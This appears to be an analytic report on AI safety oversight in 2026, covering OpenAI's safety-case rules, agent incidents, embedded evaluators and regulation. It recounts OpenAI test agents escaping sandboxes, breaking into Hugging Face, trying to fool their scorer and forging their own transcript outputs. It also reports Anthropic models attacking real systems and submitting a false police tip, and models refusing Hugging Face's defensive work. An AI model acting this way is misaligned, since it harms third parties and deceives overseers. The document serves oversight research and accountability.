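OpenAI has now adopted a form of recorded dissent for training models, but not for releasing them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines for the documents that should exist before an important training run continues. The aim is a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, like those engineers prepare in aviation and nuclear power.

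According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the training team first writes a safety case. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in its argument, independently estimates the risk, and sets out both in a dissent report. The training team must respond. The documents then go to senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research head or vice-president, any of whom can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

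The dissent report solves one of the problems from April 2025. Objecting is now somebody's job, so it doesn't take unusual courage, and the objection has to contain an argument. But the report could become routine, and a writer who objects to every run because the rules require it may have less influence than a colleague who objects once.

Individual vetoes make it more likely that a company will stop a dangerous run, and also that it will stop a safe one. Suppose that each of three reviewers would object to 60% of dangerous runs and to 5% of safe ones, and that they judge independently. The results would be:

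| Rule | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the three must object | 65% | 0.7% |
| Any one can veto | 94% | 14% |

Real reviewers would do worse than this because they read the same documents and would tend to miss the same things. Still, the veto is worthwhile if wrongly stopping a run delays it by a few weeks and wrongly approving one could cause a serious accident.

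Under the 2025 framework, a head of safety could veto a training run but could only advise against releasing the finished model, unless the chief executive had delegated the decision. In April 2025, the newer rules would have allowed Model Behavior's doubts about HH to go into a dissent report, required the product team to answer them, and let one unconvinced reviewer hold the update back. But a reviewer would still have had to veto a version that had passed its safety tests and that users preferred.

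## Two 2026 failures during safety tests and what the logs showed

Approval before release cannot prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The same month, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. OpenAI told Hugging Face nine days after the break-in began, and Anthropic told the police 81 days after the tip. The delays had less to do with gaps in the records than with who was reading the records and who was responsible for acting on them.

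### How OpenAI missed the break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. The company had switched off some safeguards, because it is hard to measure what a model can do if it refuses the tasks. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet and separate from each other. But they could all install software from one internal store, and they found ways to use it to exchange messages and get online.

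Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. Agents with no legitimate way to succeed looked for ways to cheat. A hard test needs some unsolved tasks, but an organiser could check which of them have a solution and watch agents working on the rest more closely.

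OpenAI's report gives most of this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving each other messages. An internal team notices some of this, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and a message board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The software store crashes. Staff discover that agents had gained administrator access, and rebuild it |
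| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents get online again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to start shutting down the tests |
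| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

The staff who investigated the June alert knew about the message board. When the store crashed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI's report does not explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue, or name anyone who made that decision. If staff had written up a finding with a severity rating and an owner, the warning might have reached the people who approved the restart on 7 July.

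OpenAI's alarms never detected the break-in. The alert on 19 July concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's network, and staff connected it to the break-in the next day, when they found Hugging Face passwords and similar credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had been defending itself without knowing that a call to OpenAI could have stopped the agents. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's staff first turned to Anthropic's models for help, but the models refused much of the work on safety grounds. The staff then switched to an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

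### Which records the outside investigators received

OpenAI invited two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the scope and could redact the report.

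On the first visit they received about 80 transcripts, then roughly 200 more, along with 1.2 million message board entries. Most of the entries were fragments of files, and the whole set came to more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion.

To find out how much was missing from the transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

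For the third visit, OpenAI ran a much simpler search, for any ExploitGym agent that had used the main message board during the week of the attack. It returned 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time the investigators could link 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set, though a few of the links were only probable. If the set had included the agents behind only 95% of messages, the chance of linking 99 or more would have been about 4%. Parts of many transcripts were still missing, so the investigators estimated that they had covered a little over 90% of the activity.

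The larger set also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. An external evaluator who accepts a developer's selection of relevant transcripts may miss whole kinds of misbehaviour, even if the developer chose in good faith, so it is safer to select transcripts with a simple search rule that the evaluator can check.

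### What the investigators could and could not establish

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents and checked selected passages themselves. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in.

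This choice was practical, but it weakens the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found their AI readers overlooking a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had disguised it as harmless. The investigators did not catch a reader lying, but doubted that they would have noticed.

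They estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of attackers depends on an AI reader's classification, but the broad scale is hard to doubt because the messages survive.

The evidence on motives is weaker. AI readers examined the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour. They found that 97 wanted information about the scorer, the program that marked the test, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts, so at least 86 wanted both. The records give less support for ranking these motives. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main aim was to understand the scorer, while OpenAI's report describes an attempt to steal solutions. The readers put the scorer first for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts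 first for about 30%, but the investigators had no time to check these classifications closely.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a general way to work out the answers without doing the tasks. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, so they looked for a way to fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer didn't check the transcripts, and an agent could have got full marks by submitting the answer. Even if no agent had left its sandbox, somebody would have had to read the transcripts to know whether a high score came from doing the tasks.

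Agents also tampered with the record in response to this imaginary check. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, an agent replaced a command's real output with false results. The forgeries that the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts unless those logs differ from the transcripts that METR received. A hash chain would not have helped, because it protects an entry only after the software has written it. Reviewers could check the transcripts against a second log made on a machine that the agents can't reach.

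The investigators could not explain why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, which slowed the attack considerably. They also had almost no data from after 13 July, though agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident. Although they could describe in detail how agents had divided up the attack, they were unable to assess the human decision to let the test continue in June.

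### What OpenAI changed and how it explained the break-in

OpenAI already had software that monitored models' recorded reasoning, but had used it mainly on internal coding work. It has since extended this monitoring to tests and training runs of its frontier models, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying action. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams on call can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity.

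The last rule is the most useful change because an alert reached staff on 27 June and they let the test run. Continuing seems to have been the default, and the new rule would have required a good reason for it. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but it is easier to design a monitor for an attack that has already happened.

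Pausing by default could take up a lot of staff time. If 20,000 agents each took 1,000 actions, and the monitor flagged one harmless action in 100,000, staff would get 200 false alarms. Spending half an hour on each would take 100 hours. If this led staff to dismiss alerts without reading them, OpenAI would have the same problem it had in June. The company also promised to clarify who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify an affected party and approve a restart, but its report assigns none of these powers to a named person or post.

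OpenAI blamed the break-in on a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Agents had already reached Hugging Face without permission in May, in unrelated work, and had taken over the software store in June. After these incidents, another escape was foreseeable, although the scale of the July attack may have been hard to foresee.

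### Anthropic's repeated searches of old transcripts

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the company had reviewed more than 141,000 records of such tests. It attributed the problem to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet.

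Anthropic later explained that the first search had missed a set of transcripts, and that staff found a fourth incident while preparing records for METR. The company then ran a two-stage search of 481 million transcripts. Reading each one for a minute would take a person about 4,000 working years, so any search on this scale has to rely on software. In a typical two-stage search, a fast filter picks out suspicious transcripts and a slower, more careful reader examines only those. The filter can miss incidents, so a random check of the remaining transcripts is again worthwhile.

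According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the same outside partner had built the tests in all four incidents. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, so it attacked real systems as if they were part of the exercise. An organiser could have discovered the internet connection before the test by trying to open an ordinary website from inside the sandbox. With two organisations involved, each could assume that the other had checked. The test plan should name the person who makes the check and record the result.

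Anthropic also added live monitoring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting online. The classifier blocks any action it flags, ends the task and alerts a person. This is faster than waiting for staff to answer a page, though a false alarm will ruin a legitimate test.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

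In October, the company published another review. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups what it found into four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- working around restrictions to reach protected or paid data
- getting around limits on the tool that Claude used to fetch web pages

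Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

The Philadelphia case happened on 18 July. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

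The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic's earlier searches had been poorly suited to finding it. One covered cybersecurity tests, but this test was not about cybersecurity. Another covered unreleased models, checking for escapes from sandboxes and mistakes in how staff had set the sandboxes up, but Haiku 4.5 had been on the market since 2025. The model also had not needed to escape, because the task involved using live websites. A monitor designed to detect break-ins would have treated filling in a form as normal work.

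There was also no outside complaint to prompt a search. Hugging Face could see that someone was attacking it, but Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had marked the tip as spam. This probably limited the harm, but it also left only Anthropic with a reason to investigate, and its staff would have had to search for something as ordinary as a submitted form.

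*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by suspending live web access for its internal evaluations. This should prevent a repeat, but it makes tests of web-browsing agents less realistic. An organiser could replace many live pages with copies and, for the rest, let agents read pages but require a person to approve anything they submit. The police had not agreed to take part, and because pages were chosen at random, nobody had decided whether a murder investigation was a suitable place for a test.

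### How the two cases compare

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and the Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Extensive transcripts, with some gaps and false entries | Enough to identify the model, date and task months later |
| Live review | Staff investigated an alert in June and let the test continue | No known alert in time to stop the form |
| Responsibility | Unnamed on-call staff and leaders | No publicly named person |
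| Notice to those affected | Nine days after the break-in began | 81 days after the tip |

A stored transcript lets someone reconstruct an event, but it can prevent harm only if a person or a program reads it in time and has the power to act. OpenAI's agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent alerting a human, so the warnings stayed in files that nobody was reading. A developer that reports only how many transcripts it keeps therefore tells outsiders little about its oversight. It would be more useful to report the share that a monitor checked during the test, the share that people read, and the time between an alert and a decision.

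Reviewers also need a separate list of every form, file and message that left the test environment, which would be far shorter than the transcripts of each agent's work. Someone reading such a list from Anthropic for 18 July could have noticed a murder tip without guessing in advance that a model might send one. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. That log would help staff connect events like OpenAI's in May, June and July, provided someone was responsible for reading it.

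OpenAI's failure was in detection. Once it had linked its agents to the break-in, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. In Anthropic's case, the 81 days combine the time it took to find the tip with the time it took to report it. The audit trail should record when someone first recognised the problem, because only that date would separate the two. Anthropic says it notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. It left the organisations' names out of its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

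A company can investigate an incident carefully before disclosing it publicly, but it usually shouldn't wait to privately warn those affected. Hugging Face needed to know which passwords to change, and a detective could have spent time on a false lead. In both cases, a short message about what had happened and whom to call would have been useful long before the company understood why its model had done it.

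## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in came to OpenAI's offices after the break-in had ended, and at first read only transcripts the company had selected. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, who belong to an outside organisation but work inside the developer with much the same access as its staff. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. By mid-November both companies had announced their terms, and OpenAI's were narrower than its promise.

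### Why evaluators want to work inside

External evaluators have often received a model only once it was finished and about to be released. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, calls this inadequate in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's practices, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. Evaluators cannot learn about these practices by questioning the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

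Apollo wanted this kind of access, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face case supports its first two points. The agents escaped during an internal test, after staff had seen an alert and let the test continue. Working inside the company helps less with a model that recognises tests, because it may also recognise tests run inside the company. Evaluators also need transcripts of the model's ordinary work, where it is less likely to treat the situation as a test.

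### What each company allows

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describe the two programmes, and several evaluators have published their own terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is admitted | Six people from METR; Accenture and SecureBio are also evaluators, with less access | Teams from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
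| What they see | METR has access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models and records, and in some cases approved staff |
| Who sets the scope | Anthropic's pledge covers safety practices, incidents and training as well as finished models | OpenAI and each team agree on it in advance |
| Who pays | METR takes no payment; Anthropic pays Accenture | METR and Transluce take no payment; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
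| Who may redact or delay | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, but has no veto | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Who signs the report | METR | Each team signs its own |

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can redact only material that falls into predefined categories, but it also decides what falls into them. This makes the limit on redaction weaker than it first appears. If one category were "details of training methods", for example, Anthropic could decide that it covered a sentence reporting that staff had skipped a safety check during training. The limit would be firmer if a third party settled disputes over what a category covers.

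At OpenAI, each team has a different job:

- Apollo Research has six people there for four months, examining whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
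- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's role is the least like an outside check. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the work looks much like a contractor's. This kind of help can make a model safer, but it gives the public little reason to trust the developer's account of that model.

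METR has more freedom. It agreed with OpenAI on the training run and the access, but within those limits it sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it goes. It can take samples from versions of the model saved at different points in training, and read transcripts and monitoring records from the run. Its evaluators can therefore follow up an odd finding, unless that requires looking at a different run.

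Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine human control, that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The first three are claims that something did not happen. A search that finds nothing supports them only to the extent that it was thorough, so readers will need to know how many transcripts Apollo searched and how it searched them.

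### Results that the public will not see

Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

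The agreement gives Transluce access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but forbids it to publish results about such models. This restriction is serious because most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model. If Transluce found that a similar model was deceiving its testers, Transluce could not include the finding in its public report until OpenAI released the model or changed the terms.

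Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, so OpenAI's managers would not be the only people to see findings withheld from the public. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, which, unlike Transluce, has the power to act on the findings. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so outsiders would have to trust it to act on findings they could not read.

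### What employees can tell evaluators

Written records omit a lot that employees know. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees show evaluators what they are missing (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In Von Arx's reading, only two of OpenAI's four outside teams seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

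Apollo may speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Its evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more people. This helps when an evaluator already knows whom to ask for, but not when a worried engineer wants to speak without the company knowing.

Apollo also needs corroboration before it can publish what an employee says. If an engineer tells Apollo that someone turned off a monitor for a week, Apollo can report this only if it finds independent evidence, for example in the monitoring logs, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If Apollo finds no such evidence and OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but cannot publish the claim.

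The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But it also gives the company a say over the evidence that is hardest to obtain elsewhere. A fairer rule might let the evaluator publish an unconfirmed claim, labelled as such, if two employees had made it separately. It would need an exception for claims that would reveal who made them.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential to the pilot. Readers therefore learn that evidence is missing, even though they cannot see it.

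### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR had tested a similar compromise in an earlier pilot with four companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered each company as a whole from 16 February to 16 March, so it did not have to wait for a new model to come out.

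The work had four stages:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. The company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
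4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before it planned to publish.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them the draft to notify them, and made minor edits to improve accuracy or add information. A company could therefore remove some of the evidence for a conclusion, which protected its trade secrets, but could not rewrite the conclusion.

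METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to detect and stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months. It has also red-teamed the systems companies use to monitor their own agents, and found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's.

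These publication terms did not immediately become standard. In June, a month after the report came out, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that the company's communications and legal team had to review and approve first. An evaluator's editorial independence can therefore vary between projects, so readers have to check the terms of each report.

### What a redaction statement lets a reader infer

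The Frontier Risk Report states at the start that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. A reader who trusts METR's judgement can infer that METR did not rely on decisive secret evidence or see secret evidence that would have overturned its conclusions. The published evidence is therefore a reasonable basis for assessing the argument.

The statement is consistent with the companies having removed some material. METR says they took out several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Another evaluator might have chosen differently which redactions to note.

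The statement also covers only what METR saw before the redactions, so it would not show whether a company had withheld an embarrassing record entirely. The first transcripts that OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators left out most of the activity, and a truthful statement about redactions would not have revealed the gap. Evaluators need to publish a second statement listing what they asked for and did not receive, as Transluce has promised to do.

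Some companies may also be missing from the report altogether. METR let participants withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. Suppose one company in five has a serious problem, and half of these withdraw while all the others stay. Only 11% of the companies in the final report would then have a serious problem (0.1 / 0.9), compared with 20% of those that started. METR does not say whether anyone withdrew, and it could hardly do so after promising silence.

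METR says that its dependence on good relationships with the companies affected the design of the pilot, including these terms, and smaller judgements such as how hard to resist redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. If METR held flattering claims to a lower standard, this otherwise ordinary caution would make the report as a whole more favourable to the companies than the evidence justified.

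METR stands by its conclusions, and its admissions make them easier to believe, because an evaluator protecting its reputation or its clients could have kept quiet. METR also recommends clearer standards for what future evaluators and the public should be able to see. For now, the report is better evidence of what METR concluded about the four companies than of how those companies compare with each other or with companies that did not take part.

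### A report with most of its evidence removed

Six months after the Frontier Risk Report, METR published a very different redaction statement in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

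METR found that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of this acceleration came from using AI in research and development. These findings could affect how urgently governments regulate AI, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence.

Removing the evidence was especially harmful because METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations. One careful reader is probably enough to confirm from a log that a model deleted a file, but a second group should examine evidence that experts could reasonably interpret differently. Because of the redactions, only people with special access can do so.

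METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see which parts of the argument rest on hidden material and give them less weight. The statement also makes METR's earlier one, that redactions made no difference, more credible, because readers would have had reason to treat that phrase as routine if METR had used it every time.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to request METR's full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that even a good reason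 not to publish material does not justify withholding it from a committee that has to judge the risk.

Byrne is right that these are separate questions, and Transluce's agreement with OpenAI already separates them by sending full findings to a board committee. Anthropic might still worry about leaks, and a committee of politicians may lack the expertise to interpret ambiguous technical evidence. As a compromise, the committee could choose a few specialists to read the report at Anthropic's offices and tell members whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

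### How independent the evaluators are

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a newsletter by Gyges (2026), argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. Comparing outside evaluators with bank examiners is misleading on the question of authority, since Anthropic and OpenAI admit evaluators by choice, whereas a bank cannot send its examiners away because it dislikes a report.

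Before these programmes began, METR said that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. It worried that people would assume it officially oversaw all the leading companies and would raise the alarm if anything was seriously wrong. METR's access has grown since then, but it still says that its four-company pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) likewise says that the safety of Anthropic's models remains the company's own job.

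A reader commenting on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report suggested that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. But there is some evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company and keep its access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that covers AI that automates research, and said publicly that this part did not adequately support its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access. This is one case, and the criticism did not stop a product from going on sale. Criticism that had that effect would be a harder test of the company's tolerance.

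METR has less of a financial conflict of interest than most auditors. It is funded mainly by donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. The companies give it a significant amount of free access to their models, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. This is less worrying than a fee, but if METR relies on free access, it could find that access difficult to lose. METR could help readers judge this risk by publishing the value of what each company gives it.

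Accenture, a large consulting firm, has a more obvious conflict of interest because Anthropic pays it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators. If several developers paid into a common fund and somebody else assigned the evaluators, a developer could no longer punish an unwelcome report by hiring a different firm.

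Personal ties are harder to remove. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR responds by reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. OpenAI's programme has rules on disclosing conflicts and on "cool-off periods".

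Disclosing a friendship informs readers but does not stop it from influencing a judgement. Yet few people know enough to evaluate the most advanced models, and many of them have worked or studied with the people who build them. Strict rules against such ties might leave only evaluators who would miss the important problems. Two possible first steps are to assign evaluators to companies where they have no close friends and to have a second organisation, with different ties, review the most important conclusions.

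The choice of what to evaluate can also favour a company, even if each evaluator is honest. OpenAI chose four well-regarded organisations and gave each a useful task, but the tasks leave parts of the company unexamined. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, especially since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but argues that it falls short of the access Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised on 12 September. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects these relationships to deepen.

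Better access alone will not make evaluators' results comparable. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference in October that evaluators also need the right expertise and consistent methods. She pointed out that an agent's abilities depend on the software around the model, so two evaluators may get different results from the same model if they use different software. A common format for reporting test conditions would help readers notice such differences. Transluce plans to use AEF-1, a format that the AI Evaluator Forum publishes.

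### The White House deadlines

In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety that contained four commitments but no dates. The dates came in December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to do the following:

| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
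| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring in its own minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and check that it is keeping its promises | 31 January 2027 |

All of these pledges are voluntary, and the last is only an aim. They include no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and then wait a year for the first report. A committee that met by the end of January would probably have to rely on the company's own account, because an auditor hired a month earlier would hardly have had time to check it.

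The order of the deadlines is another problem, because an auditor compares a company's conduct with a standard, and the companies do not have to finish their minimum standards until a month after they hire the auditor. The companies will also write those standards themselves, so an auditor could find that a company had fully followed its rules without assessing whether they were strict enough.

It is also unclear whether the evaluators already working inside Anthropic and OpenAI will count under the accord. OpenAI describes its four agreements as part of keeping its promises under the accord, and Anthropic says the accord covers "auditors or evaluators". But the December list refers to hiring an auditor, and METR does not accept payment for its assessments. Anthropic could cite Accenture, which it does pay. Hiring a commercial firm may be the quickest way for the other companies to meet the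 deadline, and the commitments do not specify what such a firm must be allowed to see or publish.

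## What laws and official guides require companies to record

The promises companies made under the White House accord are not legally binding, but California and New York have laws that require large developers to publish information about their safety tests. In the EU, developers can follow an official code of practice to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. The Japan AI Safety Institute, a government-backed body, offers the most detailed advice on recording a red-team exercise, which is voluntary to follow.

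### Four sets of rules

The EU's advice on testing is in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary and is not conclusive proof that a company complies with the AI Act. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the Act. Hill (2025) explained in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the EU's AI Office could enforce the Act's rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones.

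California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has the full text. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now follows SB 53 closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026).

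| | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Japanese guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | No, but the AI Act is | Yes | Yes, from January 2027 | No |
| Test records | Detailed records of safety and risk management | Published summaries of risk assessments and their results | Same as California | Full logs, with extra evidence of successful attacks |
| How long to keep them | At least ten years | Five years, but only for redacted text | Same as California | Each organisation decides |
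| Who sees them | AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | Public sees summaries; a state office gets confidential reports | Same as California | Managers and others involved |
| Who approves | The developer | The developer, with no named post | Same as California | Management approves the plan for fixes |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None |

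The ten-year figure comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, which also mentions a five-year minimum for some reports. The EU's fines could be far larger than the states'. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million, compared with a state fine of $1 million.

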